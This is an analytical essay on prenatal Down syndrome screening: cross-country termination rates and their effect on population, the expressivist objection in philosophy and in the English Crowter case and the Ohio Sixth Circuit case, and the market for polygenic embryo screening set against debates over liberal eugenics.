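After a diagnosis, women in different countries make more similar choices than the totals suggest. About 74 percent end the pregnancy in the United States, 80 percent in Norway, 86 percent in the Netherlands, 87 percent in England and 98 percent in Denmark. If American women ended pregnancies after a diagnosis as often as Danish women do, the American reduction percentage would rise from 33 to about 44. Denmark's is around 76, so most of the gap must come from how many affected pregnancies doctors detect.

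Public funding of screening seems to matter a good deal. *Countrywide Variables Associated With the Reduction of Fetuses With Down Syndrome* (2026), a study by Skotko and others, relates each country's reduction percentage to the availability and public funding of screening, mothers' ages, and national income per person, with a separate term for each country. Switching from no screening to publicly funded blood-test screening multiplied the odds of reduction by 3.24. Odds are the share of expected births prevented divided by the share not prevented, so the effect on the percentage depends on the country's starting percentage. A reduction of 5 percent would become about 15 percent, 25 percent would become 52, and 50 percent would become 76. Older mothers and higher incomes also went with larger reductions.

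These are associations, and a government may fund screening because its citizens already want it, in which case the model's estimate for funding would include some of the effect of demand. Still, Danish births dropped almost as soon as the offer widened, so the offer itself very likely has some effect.

The kind of test available is a weaker guide to the reduction percentage. In Canada the percentage stayed just above 40 from 2007 to 2015, then jumped to 53 soon after some provinces began paying for NIPT for women at increased risk. de Graaf, LaChance and colleagues (2025), in *People living with Down syndrome in Canada*, think the funding may be responsible. But NIPT became available in the United States in 2011, and births of babies with Down syndrome had not changed significantly by 2014. *Decision-making for termination of pregnancy following non-invasive prenatal testing* also finds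 no clear link between the introduction of NIPT and terminations in France, England or Germany.

The role of religion is less clear. Massachusetts General Hospital lists religious and cultural attitudes among the reasons countries differ. Yet the anti-abortion group Live Action quotes Skotko as writing that religiosity, public opinion on abortion and even public payment for abortion "were not strong predictors" in the 2026 study, which covered 33 countries over 30 years. One possible reason is that a country's religious character changes slowly, so if a statistical model has a separate term for each country, that term may absorb religion's influence. Religion can also work through the law, as it plausibly does in Malta.

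In June 2022 the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision left abortion policy to the states, while the prenatal tests stayed the same. In *Down syndrome birth rate post Dobbs decision*, Santoro, Alvarado and colleagues (2026) used birth certificates up to May 2025 to compare 20 states that restrict abortion with nine that protect it. In the restrictive states, the average monthly rate of Down syndrome births was 48.6 per 100,000 before the decision and 48.1 after it. Santoro and colleagues had expected a rise, because births of babies with a group of serious heart defects had risen in those states.

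Birth certificates miss more than half of children with Down syndrome, so those rates can show the trend but not the level. The study can rule out a large rise in such births in the restrictive states but not a modest one, because its margin of error includes an increase of up to about 12 percent over the earlier trend by the end of the period. A ban also had little to change in several of those states. De Graaf, Buckley and Skotko had estimated the reduction at only 7 percent in Kentucky and Mississippi and 12 percent in Tennessee, though it was 22 percent in Texas.

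### The Dutch "right not to know"

Only about 27 percent of Dutch women had combined screening, against more than 90 percent in Denmark. Dutch women had to pay about €160 for it, which must have put some of them off. Before 2004, an unusual rule also barred Dutch doctors from bringing up screening unless the woman had a medical reason, such as her age or a previous child with the condition.

Since then everyone has received the offer, but the law gives couples control over what they learn. According to Wilmot and colleagues, when counselors explain the right not to know, they also discuss the couple's values and each test's statistics. De Groot-van der Mooren and colleagues add that Dutch midwives tend to focus more on health education and building a relationship with the woman than on the decision itself.

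Women's attitudes may explain the low uptake better than this style of counseling does. De Groot-van der Mooren and colleagues also cite an analysis of 820 questionnaires from Dutch women, which found that the main reason for low uptake was a relatively positive attitude toward Down syndrome and a negative attitude toward termination. A woman who would continue the pregnancy in any case has less reason to test, and the right not to know may just make it easier for her to act on that view. Attitudes and counseling have probably influenced each other for so long that nobody can fully separate their effects.

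Screening reduced affected births by more than its low uptake would suggest. If the 27 percent who had combined screening had been typical of all pregnant women, and nobody else had tested, these births would have fallen by about a fifth. The actual reduction in 2013 was 41 percent. Women over 35 have far more than their share of affected pregnancies, and for years they could go straight to a diagnostic test. Doctors also offered one after an abnormal ultrasound. A minority of women can therefore account for a large part of the total reduction.

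NIPT made screening more popular, but uptake still differs between countries. *Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing (NIPT)* reports that 46 percent of pregnant women in the Netherlands took the test in 2018, the year after the country began offering it to all of them. In neighboring Belgium, which also offers it to everyone, *Population monitoring of trisomy 21* puts uptake above 75 percent.

### Births against people alive

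The number of living people with Down syndrome depends on births over many decades and on how long those people live. In Europe, yearly births in 2011 to 2015 were 54 percent lower than they would have been without terminations, but the living population in 2015 was only 27 percent smaller. De Graaf, LaChance and colleagues estimate that 22,367 people with Down syndrome lived in Canada in 2020 and that there would have been 30,922 without terminations. The population was therefore 28 percent smaller, although births were down by more than half.

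If everyone with Down syndrome lived exactly 60 years and the number of births expected without terminations never changed, the shortfall in the living population would equal the average percentage reduction in births over the past 60 years. Thirty years with no terminations, followed by thirty in which terminations reduced births by 54 percent, would produce a shortfall of 27 percent. After another thirty years at 54 percent, the shortfall would reach 54 percent, even if couples kept making the same decisions as today. The real reduction in births was more gradual, but the population shortfall lags behind it in the same way.

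To estimate the living population, de Graaf and his colleagues apply a survival curve to each year's births. They derive the curve from infant mortality in the general population, assuming that a country where more babies die also has worse medical care for children with Down syndrome. They check the results against actual counts or records of age at death where these exist. Survival improved quickly. In Canada, the median life expectancy of a child born with Down syndrome was about 4 years in 1950, 53 years in 1970 and 59 years from 2000 onward.

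In Canada and the United States, the number of people with Down syndrome has so far grown despite fewer births, because they live longer. The Canadian population with Down syndrome grew from 5,138 in 1950 to its present size, and the American one grew from 49,923 in 1950 to 220,186 in 2018. The Canadian population also grew older. In 1950, 84 percent of Canadians with Down syndrome were under 20 and fewer than 1 percent had reached 40. By 2020, 38 percent were under 20 and 30 percent had reached 40.

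This growth will eventually stop if births stay where they are. Leaving migration aside, a population with steady births and lifespans settles at the number of births per year multiplied by the average lifespan. For the United States, de Graaf, Buckley and Skotko put that average at 53 years, below the median of 58 because early deaths pull it down. If Europeans with Down syndrome live about as long, 8,031 births a year would sustain roughly 426,000 people, slightly more than were alive in 2015. The European population would then level off without shrinking, at less than half the size it would have been without terminations. By the same arithmetic, Denmark's 59 births a year in the early 2000s would have sustained about 3,100 people, and the 28 or so a year that followed would sustain about 1,500. If births stay at that level, the Danish group will shrink slowly as the larger generations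 born before 2005 grow old and die.

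## What the choice says about people already living: the expressivist objection in philosophy and in two courts

Heidi Crowter, a British campaigner who has Down syndrome, challenged her country's abortion law in court. She argued that the law sends a message that lives like hers are less valuable, and did not ask the judges to do anything about the number of people with Down syndrome. Philosophers call this kind of argument the expressivist objection. It holds that selecting against a disability expresses a negative judgment of people who live with it. The objection concerns a group's standing, so birth figures cannot show whether it is right.

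### The argument in premises

According to *Expressivist objections to prenatal screening and testing* (Boardman and Thomas, 2022), the philosopher Allen Buchanan coined the name "expressivist objection" in 1996. Buchanan criticized the argument, which disability rights advocates were already making. That same year, the feminist philosopher Susan Wendell wrote that widespread selective abortion tells people with disabilities "we do not want any more like you" (quoted in *Hostile environments?*).

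Scholars usually state only the first step and leave the rest implied, as Campbell and Stramondo (2023), in *Expressed Ableism*, point out. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Selecting against a disability expresses a negative or disrespectful judgment about people who have it.
2. Expressing such a judgment wrongs those people, so there is a moral reason not to do it.
3. Therefore there is a moral reason not to select against disability.

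Other reasons can outweigh a moral reason, so a couple could accept all three steps of the argument and still end a pregnancy. The argument also doesn't imply that the law should forbid anything. Adrienne Asch, one of the objection's best-known proponents, wanted doctors to speak differently about disability and give prospective parents fuller information, but she did not want to limit parents' options.

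Asch and her co-author Erik Parens supported the first premise by arguing that ending a pregnancy because of one trait treats a part as the whole. A prenatal test detects one trait. If a couple want a child and then end the pregnancy because of that trait, they act, in Parens and Asch's words, as though "there is no need to find out about the rest". Asch compared this to a professor who dismisses a student because of her appearance. The description fits Down syndrome testing fairly well, since the test cannot show how severe the disability will be or what the child would be like.

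The first premise is about people already living, but prospective parents pass over a possible child. Asch's argument connects the two only if people with the condition see themselves in the fetus, and only some of them do.

Critics also object that nobody can say exactly what the message is. Campbell and Stramondo list several candidates from the literature, including that people with disabilities should not exist, that they have less worth, and that they are not worth the burdens they impose. Campbell and Stramondo think this vagueness does little to weaken the expressivist objection, citing the example of Rebecca Cokley, a disability rights advocate with dwarfism. During her cesarean, the anesthesiologist suggested to her obstetrician that they tie her tubes. He may have thought that people with dwarfism make unfit parents, or that no more of them should be born. Cokley could not tell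 which, but she had good reason to suspect disrespect.

### Does a couple's decision send a message?

The message might come from the couple, the screening program or the law. In *The expressivist objection to prenatal diagnosis*, Holm distinguishes the choices of individual parents from the social practice around them, and warns that a reply that works against one version of the objection may fail against another.

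Buchanan's reply is strongest when applied to couples' decisions. He argues that a decision expresses a judgment only if nobody could be moved to make it, or could rationally make it, without accepting the judgment. A couple may end a pregnancy because they fear for their marriage, cannot afford the care, or worry about what will happen to the child after they die, and still regard people with Down syndrome as their equals.

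This shows that couples can make the choice without looking down on people with Down syndrome, but not that they actually do. Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, compares the choice to missing an uncle's birthday party. A nephew could have many innocent reasons to stay away, but they are irrelevant if he actually stayed away because he can't stand his uncle. Couples' real motives are an empirical question, and we can't infer them from termination rates, just as we can't infer motives from the blocks in Schelling's row.

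Magnusson also thinks that harmless-sounding motives can rest on false assumptions. A couple who fear the strain on their family may assume that raising a child with a disability brings little reward. Some couples do assume this, but misjudging how a child would affect one's own family is very different from feeling contempt for disabled people.

Holm defends the narrower claim that the decision expresses a negative attitude toward the disability, though not necessarily a discriminatory one toward people. Some couples who end a wanted pregnancy do not expect another, so they are not choosing between two possible children. Holm infers that they think the world is better without this child. That does not quite follow, because a couple could believe that the child would have a good life and still doubt that they could cope. Holm argues more convincingly that someone who regards the condition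 as part of who she is may reasonably take a negative judgment of it as a judgment of her.

Campbell and Stramondo consider three meanings of "express" in the first premise and reject the argument on each. If it means deliberately communicating, the premise is false of nearly everyone, because couples facing this decision are thinking about their own lives and not trying to tell other people anything.

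Suppose instead that it means giving evidence of a prejudice. Then the premise is true of some parents, such as one who fears that a child with Down syndrome would make it harder for the family to fit in at their country club. But on this reading, the parent's wrong is revealing the prejudice, not having it. Revealing it may even do some good, since other people can then confront or avoid the parent.

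The remaining possibility is that selective termination has a social meaning whoever performs it, as burning a flag does. Some critics link it to the forced sterilizations of the eugenics era. Campbell and Stramondo answer that most people know too little of that history to make the connection. They also argue that if the act had a fixed meaning, as a vulgar gesture does, innocent motives would not fully excuse it. Many scholars defend selection by pointing to such motives, so Campbell and Stramondo conclude that it probably has no fixed meaning. This last argument is weak, because scholars who write about the ethics of screening are a poor sample of the public.

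The case for unintended messages is stronger than these readings suggest. Holm argues that people do not fully control what their acts express, because witnesses draw inferences and are sometimes justified in drawing them. *Disability, Offense, and the Expressivist Objection to Medical Aid in Dying* makes a similar argument about assisted death. But a justified inference needs grounds, and someone who knows only that a couple ended a pregnancy after a diagnosis, not why, has little basis for one.

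Campbell and Stramondo recommend replacing the standard argument with two others. In both, "ableist" describes attitudes that disrespect people because of their disabilities, in a society that already disadvantages them unjustly. According to their Ableist Motivation Argument, there is a moral reason not to select against disability when the motive would be ableist, even if nobody ever finds out. They compare such a choice to photographing a stranger with dwarfism to laugh at the picture with friends, which wrongs the stranger even if he never learns of it. The argument does not apply to couples who act from other motives.

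Their Expressive Harms Argument is about consequences. If people see prejudice in certain acts of selection, and this hurts people with disabilities, there is a reason to avoid those acts even when the perception is wrong. They cite research that connects public stigma with poorer health, lower self-esteem, loneliness, and discrimination in jobs and housing, but that research is about stigma in general and does not isolate any effect of selective termination.

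Scale is also a problem, as it was with Ithaca's railway. Observers are struck by the high percentage of couples who terminate after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but a single couple hardly changes that percentage. Campbell and Stramondo leave the puzzle open but sketch some answers. One could accept that a negligible contribution gives no reason to refrain. One could say that it is wrong to contribute to a collective harm, however little. Or one could deny that single acts are always negligible, since an act may hurt one person deeply or, with some small probability, reach a very wide audience.

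For the deep wound, they cite Deborah Kent, a writer blind since birth. When the family learned that her baby could see, Kent's husband rushed to phone her parents, and she listened quietly while they celebrated. The memory still hurt years later. But Kent was listening to her own family, whereas most people with Down syndrome never hear about a particular couple's decision. They are much more likely to hear a national percentage, which no couple controls.

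### When the sender is a health service

Magnusson thinks the objection works better against public screening programs than against couples. Couples' motives vary, but the people who design a program often write down their reasons. He mentions American health systems that encourage genetic testing because fewer children will then need costly care. Denmark's 1977 committee is an even clearer case because it calculated the savings.

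A defender of screening can still distinguish a condition from the people who have it. Buchanan concedes that anyone who recommends testing to avoid disability is saying that there should be fewer people with disabilities in the future. But he says we devalue disabilities because we value the welfare and opportunities of the people who have them. Others compare this to oncology, where doctors want there to be less cancer and nobody takes that as an insult to cancer patients.

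Magnusson's best reply is that the patient still exists after a cure. A treatment for the heart defects that often accompany Down syndrome would fit the analogy, because the same child would live with a healthier heart. Selective termination prevents the condition by ensuring that the child is not born.

He also questions whether a disability always makes life worse. On Martha's Vineyard in the late nineteenth century, about one baby in 155 was born deaf, but deafness carried little disadvantage or stigma because so many hearing residents signed. Some people also do not regard their disability as separate from themselves, so it is hard for them to hear a judgment of the disability without hearing a judgment of themselves. Buchanan and his co-authors reply that this holds for Deaf culture but that it is less plausible to speak of a Down syndrome culture.

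Even if a program expresses a low opinion of people with a disability, a critic of the expressivist objection can deny that this wrongs them. The bioethicist Timothy Murphy points out that they can still study, travel, form relationships and receive accommodations while other people decline to have children with disabilities. Their legal protections have also grown while screening has spread. This is good evidence that screening has not yet deprived them of their legal standing, though the state could still be insulting them while protecting them.

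Magnusson's answer comes from relational egalitarianism, the view that equality means relating to each other as equals in status, not only having equal shares of goods. On this view, a state must treat its citizens with equal concern and respect and must be seen to do so. Magnusson borrows an example from Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes in which racially segregated public washrooms are equal in number and quality, and the legislators bear no malice but are just pandering to white voters. The law would still demean Black citizens, because its meaning also depends on its history and on the reasons anyone could give for it.

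If that is right, a health ministry cannot remove a screening program's message simply by changing the program's stated purpose. Denmark declared in 2004 that its program was not meant to prevent births, but on this account one would also have to look at how the program works and what else could justify it. Holm suggests that a program might send no such message if society met all the reasonable needs of people with disabilities and their carers, planners did not consider savings, and counseling was unbiased. He thought the practice of his day fell well short of this.

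Magnusson applies his account to an imagined state program that tests for achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism, so that parents can avoid having a child with it. Many of the difficulties that people with dwarfism face come from stigma and poor accommodation. The state could not plausibly say that it was protecting their welfare, so they could reasonably take the program to mean that they have inferior status. He thinks the state should withdraw support from such a test and spend the money on accommodation instead. He puts Tay-Sachs disease, which can cause a child to have a short life of great suffering, at the other extreme. In that case, the parents' interest in avoiding the condition may outweigh the expressivist complaint.

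Down syndrome falls somewhere between, and Magnusson does not place it. Its medical and intellectual effects don't come only from other people's attitudes, yet many adults with Down syndrome live well, and better support has made a large difference. Magnusson also allows that a test would be less suspect if it were offered to help parents prepare. Denmark now lists that purpose first, but most couples there do not use a diagnosis to prepare.

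### What people with genetic conditions and their families think

Boardman and Thomas combined two British studies from 2017 to 2019, with 84 interviews in all. Gareth Thomas interviewed 22 parents of children with Down syndrome. Felicity Boardman conducted 62 interviews about inherited conditions, mostly with people who had one themselves. Her interviewees included 14 people with spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, 11 with cystic fibrosis, 10 with haemophilia or a related bleeding disorder, and 9 with thalassaemia, a blood disorder that can require regular transfusions. Neither researcher asked about the expressivist objection, but interviewees in both studies raised versions of it.

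Harriet, a 21-year-old with type II spinal muscular atrophy, felt that a screening program implied that people like her were a mistake. Lucas, who has the same condition, made Asch's argument from experience. People who meet him notice his wheelchair rather than his dark hair or brown eyes, and he thought prospective parents would see a fetus with his condition the same way.

Others wanted more prevention. Aman, who is 50 and spends weeks at a time sick in bed with thalassaemia, thought people should be forced to stop knowingly passing it on. Niall, who had worked on the railways until type IV spinal muscular atrophy began to weaken him in middle age, called it a cruel disease and wanted it stopped. Even people with forms of the same condition disagreed. The objection tended to come from those who had lived with a fairly stable condition since early childhood and considered it part of themselves.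 Those whose condition came late, got worse or made them ill more often saw it as a disease separate from who they were, and cared less about the objection.

Boardman and Thomas found that people who suffered more from stigma tended to be less sensitive to the hurtful message of screening. Nyasia, aged 20, said that thalassaemia was a source of shame in her community and could make it harder for her and her brothers to marry. She hid it, and she thought screening it out would spare people heartache. The parents of children with Down syndrome, by contrast, generally described friendly neighbors, a good public image and a community of families. They were more critical of screening, seemingly because they had a sense of belonging that its message could threaten, and some feared that screening would destroy their community.

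Nyasia described her difficulties mainly in terms of other people's attitudes, which on Magnusson's account counts against screening, yet she favored it. Her view is a problem for his account but does not refute it, since thalassaemia also causes serious illness and her community's attitudes may be unjust. It does show that a state that withdrew a test on behalf of everyone with a condition could not assume they would all be grateful.

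The study cannot show how common these views are, because the researchers found many interviewees through charities, support networks and patient registries. On Down syndrome, they interviewed only parents, not people with the condition. The parents' criticism fell well short of a demand for abolition, since both studies found wide support for making reproductive technologies available.

### *Crowter*: an English law and its message

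Crowter brought her case in 2020 with Maire Lea-Wilson, whose young son Aidan has Down syndrome. They challenged section 1(1)(d) of the Abortion Act 1967, which permits a termination if two doctors see a substantial risk that the child would be "seriously handicapped". Since 1990 this ground has had no time limit, whereas most abortions must take place before 24 weeks. They asked the courts to declare the provision incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament on this basis, but a declaration would have put pressure on Parliament to reconsider.

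The claimants initially based part of their case on the rights of the fetus. Two High Court judges dismissed the whole case in *Crowter and Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2021). The claimants could not appeal on that ground because the Convention gives the unborn no rights. Their remaining argument was almost purely the expressivist objection. According to the Court of Appeal's *Crowter v SS for Health and Social Care* (2022), Crowter and Aidan argued that the law reinforces negative stereotypes by sending a message that their lives are less valuable.

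Their argument relied on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. In a 2012 case about descriptions of Roma people, the European Court of Human Rights had held that sufficiently serious negative stereotyping of a group can interfere with its members' private lives by affecting their sense of identity and self-worth.

The three appeal judges unanimously rejected the claim in November 2022. According to the Court of Appeal's official summary, *Crowter and Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2022), they accepted that the law upsets and offends many people with disabilities. But they held that people's perception of a message is not enough by itself to interfere with their rights. Lord Justice Underhill, who gave the main judgment, said the law's terms or effects would have to convey the message unequivocally by an objective standard. He found that they did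 not, since many people draw a firm line at birth and deny that terminating a fetus implies anything about the living. The court also held that, even if the law had interfered with rights, Parliament had wide discretion to strike the balance it did.

Underhill also distinguished a law that reflects old prejudices from one that causes them. *Human rights and foetal impairment grounds for abortion* (Tongue, 2023) quotes this distinction. Lord Justice Peter Jackson came closer to the claimants' view. He was inclined to accept that the disability ground contributes to discriminatory attitudes, but thought its effect on the two claimants was not serious enough to breach their rights.

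Herring and Robinson, in *A right to live without stigma?*, find it hard to accept the line Underhill draws at birth. They think the statute implies something about living people with the same condition, because it refers to how the child would be if born. The wording does make it hard to say that this ground for abortion is only about fetuses. But we can't tell from the wording why Parliament thought the condition relevant, and concern for the parents is one possibility.

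Tongue thinks the court applied the law correctly but that the disability ground still harms people by denying them recognition as equals. A United Nations disability committee had criticized that ground in 2017 and recommended a change. Neither Tongue nor Herring and Robinson conclude that abortion should be harder to get. Herring and Robinson observe that the objection would not apply to a law permitting abortion for any reason or to one forbidding all abortion, because neither would single out disability. Tongue would repeal the ground and widen the other grounds for abortion after 24 weeks. Few terminations for Down syndrome happen that late. Tongue's figure of 19 for 2019 must refer only to those after 24 weeks.

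Laver (2023), in *Crowter Euro campaign*, reports that Crowter then posted an application to the Strasbourg court in late August 2023 and wrote on Twitter that "it's wrong to screen out people like us". It is unclear whether the court has ruled on it.

### Ohio: stigma as a reason for a ban

A court in the United States considered the same worry, this time in a challenge to a law restricting abortion. A 2017 Ohio law makes it a felony for a doctor to perform an abortion knowing that the woman wants it, even in part, because the fetus has or may have Down syndrome. The woman commits no crime. Abortion providers sued, and a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect.

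In April 2021 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, voted nine to seven in Preterm-Cleveland v. McCloud to let the state enforce its law barring doctors from performing an abortion when they know the woman's reason is Down syndrome. The majority accepted that Ohio had legitimate interests in protecting people with Down syndrome from the stigma of selective abortion, protecting women from pressure by doctors, and protecting the ethics of the medical profession. The providers argued that the law banned some abortions before viability, which Supreme Court precedent did not then allow. The majority disagreed because a woman could still go to a doctor who did not know her reason.

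The English and American judges disagreed less about stigma than their rulings suggest. Crowter had to prove that a law interfered with her own rights. Ohio only had to show that reducing stigma was a legitimate aim, not how much stigma selective termination causes or how much the ban would remove. Jackson could have accepted Ohio's premise about stigma and still ruled against Crowter.

Ohio's law also seems unlikely to send the message its supporters intended. It singles out Down syndrome, as the English law singles out serious disability, but does so to protect people with the condition. Someone with another condition might ask why the state defends only that group from stigma. And if a woman avoids the ban by not telling her doctor her reason, the law discourages a conversation in which the doctor could correct a false picture of life with Down syndrome.

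The law has since changed twice. In 2022 the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision removed the federal right on which the providers had relied. In November 2023 Ohio voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution. Before viability, the state may now burden that right only to advance the woman's own health, and only by the least restrictive means. Protecting a third party's social standing is not on its face a permitted reason, so it is very doubtful that the ban can apply before viability, regardless of how the Sixth Circuit viewed the state's interest in 2021.

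### An objection that does not depend on totals

Ohio's law could have changed the official message without affecting any births, if every woman affected had kept her reason to herself. The expressivist objection doesn't depend on a fall in numbers either. In Norway, terminations rose steeply while the rate of live births stayed flat, so a Norwegian who finds selective termination insulting had more reason to feel insulted in 2021 than in 1999.

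A group can also shrink without much of an insult to its members. Campbell and Stramondo mention women who take folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida, a defect of the spine. This reduces the number of people born with the condition, but observers are much less likely to see it as a rejection of people with spina bifida than screening out embryos.

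## Embryo screening for sale: liberal eugenics and its critics

Couples who conceive through in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos, and a few American companies now sell genetic predictions to help them choose among them. Polygenic embryo screening estimates an embryo's chance of developing diseases that many genes influence, such as diabetes and schizophrenia. Some companies also predict traits such as height and intelligence. The service fits liberal eugenics, the view that parents, not the state, may choose their children's genetic traits, because no government runs it or tells parents what to prefer. Critics doubt that removing the state's role fixes what was wrong with eugenics.

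### What parents can buy

Orchid Health in California calculates only health risks, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Herasight in North Carolina also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics in New York adds eye color, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Screening can cost up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo in 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies*.

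The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, so the practice is still rare.

Two customers who spoke to NPR turned to embryo screening because of illnesses they had seen up close. Christian Ward, an accountant in Las Vegas, has type 1 diabetes and did not want to pass it on. Max Reilly, a Canadian, mainly wanted to lower the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but he and his wife also hoped for the smartest children they could have.

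The Post reports that IVF patients already routinely test their embryos for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down syndrome. Polygenic ranking therefore usually starts after a couple have set aside any embryo with an extra chromosome 21. The earlier test checks whether an embryo has an abnormality, whereas a polygenic score only estimates the odds of a trait or disease.

### How a score ranks embryos

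A polygenic score is a weighted count of the genetic variants that raise the risk of a disease. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, present a free calculator that estimates how much a couple can gain by choosing the embryo with the lowest score. It uses a standard model in which everyone has an underlying liability to the disease, and those whose liability exceeds a threshold develop it:

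liability = polygenic score + other genetic factors + everything else

Liability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 0.87 percent of people develop schizophrenia, which puts the threshold 2.38 standard deviations above the average. The score explains about 7 percent of the variation in liability.

Embryos from the same couple share both parents, so the variance of their schizophrenia scores is only half that in the general population. The standard deviation among them is therefore √(0.07/2), or about 0.19. The lowest of four scores is on average about one standard deviation below the couple's mean, so choosing that embryo lowers the child's expected liability by roughly 0.19. Because the threshold for schizophrenia is far out in the tail of the distribution, this small shift would cut the risk to an average couple's child from 0.87 percent to about 0.5 percent.

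That calculation assumes that any of the four embryos would become a baby if transferred. Many embryos fail to implant or are miscarried, and Klausner and colleagues show that earlier predictions were too optimistic because they ignored this. Using the average number of possible births still overstates the gain. Suppose a couple is equally likely to have one embryo that could be born or three. With one, they have no choice and gain nothing. With three, the lowest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations below their mean. Their expected gain is therefore 0.42 standard deviations, but a couple certain to have two such embryos would expect 0.56.

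### A 35 percent reduction that helps one child in 830

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) shows in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) that a large relative reduction in risk can be a small absolute one. PGT-P is the clinical name for polygenic embryo screening. For parents of European ancestry, screening might reduce a child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 percent. Because only 0.34 percent of Americans have the disease, the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points.

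Out of 10,000 children, 34 would develop type 1 diabetes without screening and 22 would with it, so about 830 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. If each couple paid Orchid's 2025 price for four embryos, preventing that case would cost about $8.3 million, not including IVF. This calculation is a little unfair to the companies because the same test also covers other diseases.

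Couples with a family history can gain much more. The first row below is ASRM's example and the others come from Klausner and colleagues.

| Disease and couple | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Couples screened per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, average risk | 0.34% | 0.22% | 35% | 0.12 points | 830 |
| Type 1 diabetes, one affected child and high parental scores | 4.45% | 2.24% | 50% | 2.21 points | 45 |
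| Schizophrenia, one affected parent | 7.95% | 6.43% | 19% | 1.52 points | 66 |
| Coronary artery disease, excluding only the highest-scoring embryos | 8.3% | 7.91% | 5% | 0.39 points | 256 |

The schizophrenia example has a smaller relative risk reduction than the first diabetes example but nearly 13 times the absolute benefit. Anyone who compares services by relative reduction alone could easily misjudge which couples screening helps most.

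All these figures are predictions. Most of the diseases begin in adolescence or later, so nobody can yet compare screened children's health with the predictions. Researchers can instead test the scores on adult siblings. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested breast cancer scores on 184 Chinese women from families in which one sister had the disease and another did not. A woman with cancer had a higher score than a woman without it about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Women in the top tenth of scores had about four times the odds of cancer, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

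Wang and colleagues then simulated choices among real embryos from 310 IVF cycles. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score, instead of the one that looked best under the microscope, lowered the chosen embryo's risk ranking by 12 percentile points on average. The reduction was 10 points when they excluded embryos with chromosomal abnormalities. These couples were also unusually likely to have several embryos to choose from. About 55 percent of the cycles at their clinic that tested for single-gene disorders produced at least three usable embryos, compared with 28 percent of cycles that tested only for abnormal chromosome numbers. Wang and colleagues stress that a lower percentile is not a demonstrated health benefit.

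Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that the evidence does not support the accuracy of embryo scores, least of all for complicated traits like IQ. The companies answer that they have validated their predictions carefully, but Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* concedes that customers will struggle to interpret results unless companies validate their scores and disclose their methods.

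### Banned in Britain, sold in the United States

Polygenic embryo screening is illegal in Britain. Peter Thompson, who heads the country's fertility regulator, explains why in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*. British clinics may test embryos only for purposes listed in law. They can test for a serious condition if there is a particular risk of it, usually because the patients or their families carry it, but they can't screen for the ordinary risks everyone has. Thompson adds that clinics may not use polygenic results from abroad to choose an embryo.

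Some British couples send their embryos' data to American companies anyway, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*. A clinic can hardly enforce the ban if a patient asks for a particular embryo and does not say why. Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded a London clinic, doubts that a judge would make such a patient accept a different one. Ohio's ban on abortions because of Down syndrome is hard to enforce for the same reason. Thompson denies that data protection law gives couples a right to their embryos' data, while Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* argues that they have one.

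In the United States, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) says that doctors should not offer the screening outside supervised research and that choosing traits such as height is not part of reproductive medicine. ASRM is a professional society, not a regulator, and companies still sell both the screening and trait selection.

### The genetic supermarket

The philosophical defense of such a market is older than the technology. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" that would meet parents' individual specifications, within certain moral limits. He thought biologists were wrong to treat genetic engineering as a design problem, in which somebody must specify the best kind of person. In his view, the supermarket's great virtue was that no central decision would fix the future human type.

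Nozick saw that parents might choose too many children of one sex. He suggested that a government could then require clinics to pair each couple who wanted a boy with a couple who wanted a girl. If one sex was more popular, couples who wanted it could pay others to complete the pair. Without a government, a charity might offer bonuses for the scarcer sex, or the sex ratio might shift and family life adapt. So even the original genetic supermarket allowed for someone to monitor the sex ratio and correct it.

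The philosopher Nicholas Agar developed the best-known version of liberal eugenics. Sparrow (2010) sets out the argument in *Liberalism and Eugenics* before attacking it. Parents already shape their children through schooling and upbringing, and Agar sees no moral difference between this and shaping them through genes. He also rejects a firm line between treating disease and improving healthy children, because modern diets and medicine have already changed what counts as normal. Liberal eugenics differs from the coercive eugenics of the 1930s because individuals choose and many different ways of life survive.

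Agar knew that free choice alone might not protect this variety. He therefore distinguished life plans, such as becoming a ballet dancer, from capacities, such as height or intelligence, that help people pursue them. Parents can influence a child's capacities but can't determine which plan the child will adopt. Growing to seven feet two would greatly help a child who wants to play basketball, but it would be disastrous for one who wants to be a jockey. Agar concluded that parents should make only changes that would benefit the child whatever life the child later chose.

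In June 2026, the economist David Friedman restated the case without this restriction in *The Right Kind of Eugenics*. He defines improvement as giving parents "more nearly the children they want" and compares state eugenics to central economic planning. He thinks governments can help mainly by not interfering, for example by not banning surrogacy or embryo selection. He shares some of the older eugenicists' hopes, since he would like more people to be smart, honest and kind, but he considers their methods largely immoral and does not trust governments with the task.

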